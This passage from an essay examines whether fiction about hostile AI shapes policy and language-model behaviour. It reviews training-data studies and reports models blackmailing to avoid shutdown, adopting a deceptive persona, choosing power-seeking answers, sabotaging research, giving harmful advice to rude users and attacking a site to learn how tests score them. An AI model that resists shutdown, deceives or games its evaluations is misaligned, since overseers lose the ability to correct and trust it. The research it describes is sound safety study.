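The second case is weaker. On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required companies to tell the government about safety tests on their most powerful AI models. The Associated Press reported that at Camp David he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Its source was Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had watched it with him. On the film's effect, Reed said only that it gave Biden more to worry about if he wasn't worried already. The White House had been negotiating safety commitments with AI companies before the film reached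 cinemas that July, so an order of some kind was likely anyway. The film may have made Biden more interested in the order, which could have helped to get it finished.

In the third case, there is evidence that a policymaker read the story but none that he acted on it. Vice President J. D. Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read Kokotajlo's paper, meaning *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. OpenBrain's committee faces the same dilemma in the scenario. In July 2025, the administration published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. Vance may have taken the danger seriously and still concluded that America had to go faster, which is not what Kokotajlo wanted.

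### Do such images misdirect officials?

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. It came from a project with researchers in Cambridge, including Cave and Dihal, who later surveyed the British public about AI. According to the report, popular stories concentrate too much on robots in human form and swing between extreme hopes and fears. People who expect a robot rebellion may overlook software that decides who gets a loan, and officials may regulate the wrong thing or delay useful research.

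The loan software is a good example because it has no face and would make a dull film. But the three cases from Washington only partly support the complaint. After *WarGames*, officials worked on password security and ignored the idea of computers acting on their own. Biden's order covered the most powerful models, but also fraud, privacy and discrimination, which the film he saw was not about. Civil servants wrote both policies, and they had their own lists of problems.

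Defenders of these stories can also reply that some of them are about the less visible danger. Forster's story has no robots with metal faces, and Leinster's logics are household appliances. The criticism fits the posters for *The Terminator*, but it fits fiction about networks less well. Officials can also be too calm. If a danger is real but hasn't happened yet, they will have to imagine it, and they will probably use images they already have.

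### How a model might learn to play the villain

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection (pretraining), then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant (post-training). During pretraining, the model learns how people write about almost everything, including AI. If most of the AIs in the collection lie and resist shutdown, the model may predict lies and resistance when it continues a text about a cornered AI. When the text is a set of instructions telling the model that it *is* that AI, the prediction becomes its behaviour.

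Alexander Turner, whose earlier theorem suggested that most goals favour staying on, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) that training data about misaligned AI could already be making AI systems misaligned. He called on AI companies to test this. Gwern had already used the idea in a 2022 story, in which an AI called HQU reads about Clippy and wonders whether it might be Clippy.

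*Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes an experiment in which a model adopted a behavior it had only seen described. Researchers trained the model on sentences stating that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin, but gave it no examples of Pangolin speaking German. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

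The article also reports that while Anthropic was training Claude 4, the model sometimes took on the personality of a deceptive AI from one of the company's own research papers, probably because transcripts from that research were in the training data. Anthropic had to train this behavior out. The text responsible was a safety paper, so nonfiction warnings can have this effect too. But Turner told Transformer that the general theory was "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

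### Changing what a model reads

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models, with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers each, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per model, and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively, including those about HAL. This cut the collection by roughly 9 per cent. For others, they added about 1 per cent of new text, written by AI systems, in which an AI facing a difficult choice behaved either badly or well.

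They then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers. The bad answer always offered something useful to a machine with almost any goal, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. One question comes from *AI 2027*, so that scenario has influenced research in at least one definite way. In the question, the model is designing its own successor, as Agent-4 does, and must choose between making it loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model's own.

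The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers left out the situations in the other 1,503 to test whether anything the models learned would carry over to them.

| Text about AI in training | Bad answers on matching questions | Bad answers on separate questions | Bad answers on matching questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
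| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AI added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

For the last column, the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

Text about AI clearly affects models' answers. Removing it reduced the bad answers, and adding good examples reduced them much more. The effect of bad examples is harder to interpret. A model that guessed at random would score 50 per cent, so the 51 per cent in the third row may mean the model had no preference rather than a preference for bad answers. On the separate questions, the bad examples had no effect. They had a large effect when they came at the very end of pretraining, and that effect lasted through post-training.

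Oddly, after post-training, the model that had seen bad examples throughout behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train out of bad behaviour if it has learned early what that behaviour looks like. If so, deleting every story about a murderous computer from the training data could make later training harder.

These results concern writing about AI in general. The filter removed news and research along with science fiction, and the added documents included lecture notes, news articles and film plots. Tice and colleagues tested stories separately, but only ones with good AIs. They used 5,219 works of fiction rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These works averaged nearly 170,000 tokens each, the length of a long novel, and improved the models'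 answers far less than the short documents did.

The comparison wasn't quite fair to Huck, because the short documents dealt with the same situations as the questions. But most of a novel is also about scenery, plot and other people, so it contains little information about how an AI should behave. The same is presumably true of novels about bad AIs.

### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

Anthropic has since investigated why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in the 2025 shutdown test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations: training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, training in other skills might have produced it as an unexpected side effect, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned in pretraining.

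They concluded that a gap in safety training was mainly to blame. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations, but in the blackmail test the model was working on its own with access to e-mail. They think it treated the instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go, having "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. A related test, in which the model could sabotage research, fits this explanation well. The model behaved much worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, because safety training had taught it how Claude behaves, but its idea of other AIs still came from elsewhere.

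Anthropic put the point more strongly in public, where it said it believed it had found the "original source" of the behaviour (Euronews, 2026). According to The Next Web (2026), the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description covers *The Terminator*, but also newspaper columns, research papers and much of the literature on AI risk.

To test the theory, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on new stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document setting out how Claude should behave. The models misbehaved significantly less, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Training on another 12,000 stories cut misbehaviour further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories described the characters' thoughts and feelings as they set boundaries or stayed calm in difficult conversations. Training on a large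 set of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

Currie worried that novelists make readers overconfident by telling them exactly what a character is thinking. Anthropic wanted stories because this access to a character's thoughts can show a model why the character acts well. In another experiment, training on examples in which an AI refused to misbehave reduced bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, but adding the AI's reasons reduced it to 3 per cent.

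The experiments are better evidence that the remedy works than that science fiction caused the blackmail, since a remedy can work without revealing the cause of a problem. Showing that science fiction was the cause would require training a large model without it and repeating the test, which Anthropic hasn't reported doing.

Material other than fiction can also reduce this kind of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate to about 1 per cent with a small set of conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also reduced it, using documents that discuss the rules a model should follow.

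Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has passed a test for blackmail in which Opus 4 blackmailed people up to 96 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test, but the model still misbehaved more than later models in situations unlike those scenarios.

### Models also learn from human characters

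AI models may copy human characters in stories as well as fictional machines. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of these, the person asking for help turns rude and the adviser gives friendly-sounding but subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and never with polite ones. A version trained without those 100 stories gave harmful advice to rude users less than 1 per cent of the time.

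The models also picked up attitudes that no character stated. In one set of stories, advisers helped with spreadsheets willingly enough, but their body language suggested that they hated it. A model trained on these stories chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model trained on neutral stories.

Some characters influenced the model more than others. In one experiment, helpful advisers started talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive ones talked about crows, or the other way round. The model copied the helpful advisers in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive ones in about 10 per cent. *Story Imprinting* calls this the affinity effect, meaning that a model learns most from characters who are already like it.

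If the effect applies to novels, the most obvious villains may be the least dangerous to train on, because they are so unlike a polite assistant. Ellison's AM tortures people and enjoys it. Williamson's humanoids are closer to an assistant, since they are courteous, patient and eager to help, but they operate on the brains of people who complain. No one has tested this, and the stories in the experiment were only 500 to 1,000 words long and had hardly any plot. Training a finished model on thousands of similar stories is also very different from including a few novels in pretraining.

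The results are hard to blame on stories about AI in particular, because a model could have learned blackmail from crime novels, which are full of people who blackmail someone to save themselves.

### Other explanations

A science fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article thought the theory was backwards. In his view, AIs misbehave in both fiction and reality because misbehaviour makes sense from their point of view. Omohundro and Bostrom argued much the same, and their argument applies even to an AI that was never trained on fiction.

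The models' explanations fit either view. Kutasov and colleagues give an example in which a model reasons that its goal is to serve American interests, that it can't do so once decommissioned, and that it should therefore use the affair. Avoiding decommissioning is clearly an instrumental goal here, but machines in novels reason the same way, so a model imitating one would write the same thing.

The experiments with small models can't settle the matter. A model with 6.9 billion parameters can choose between two answers, but Tice and colleagues acknowledge that it can't carry out a long task with tools. It also probably can't work out a strategy it hasn't encountered, so filtering its training data may help because it has no other source of bad ideas. A much more capable system might reinvent the strategy. Repeating the experiment on a large model would test this, but even with small models,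 each run took about 20,000 hours of computing time, equivalent to more than two years on a single advanced chip.

Another possibility, which Turner mentioned to Transformer, is that researchers find the misbehaviour earlier writers predicted because they look for it. The blackmail test, for example, follows a scripted scenario with a threatened machine, a guilty secret and a deadline. OpenAI's agents were not following a script when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and they seemed to be seeking information about how a test scored them. A thriller villain would be unlikely to have that motive, but AI research papers discuss it at length.

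These explanations can all be partly true. A model might learn from fiction that a threatened AI fights back, independently infer that fighting back would help with its task, and do it in a test whose author expected it to.

### How much can one novel do?

Developers can respond to stories about hostile AI without asking anyone to stop writing them. They can leave the stories out of the training data, label them as bad examples, or add more stories about good AI. According to Transformer, *AI 2027* favors the last option and suggests giving an AI a million stories about AIs that cooperate with people. Tice and colleagues' results support adding good examples over removing bad ones, though short, specific documents worked better than novels.

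A single novel is a very small part of what a model reads. A book of 90,000 words comes to about 120,000 tokens, so its share of the training text in that study would have been

120,000 ÷ 550 billion ≈ 1 in 4.6 million.

The researchers added about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about badly behaved AI throughout training, equivalent in length to 46,000 such novels. These documents raised the rate of bad answers by six percentage points on matching questions and had no effect on the rate for other questions. Even the documents added late in training, which had the largest effect, were equivalent in length to more than 4,000 novels.

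A famous story adds more to a model's training data than its own text, because thousands of people review, summarize and joke about it. HAL is so common on the web that the researchers used him as an example of what their filter removes. Few people have reviewed *Computer One*, and there is no evidence that it has affected any model's behaviour.
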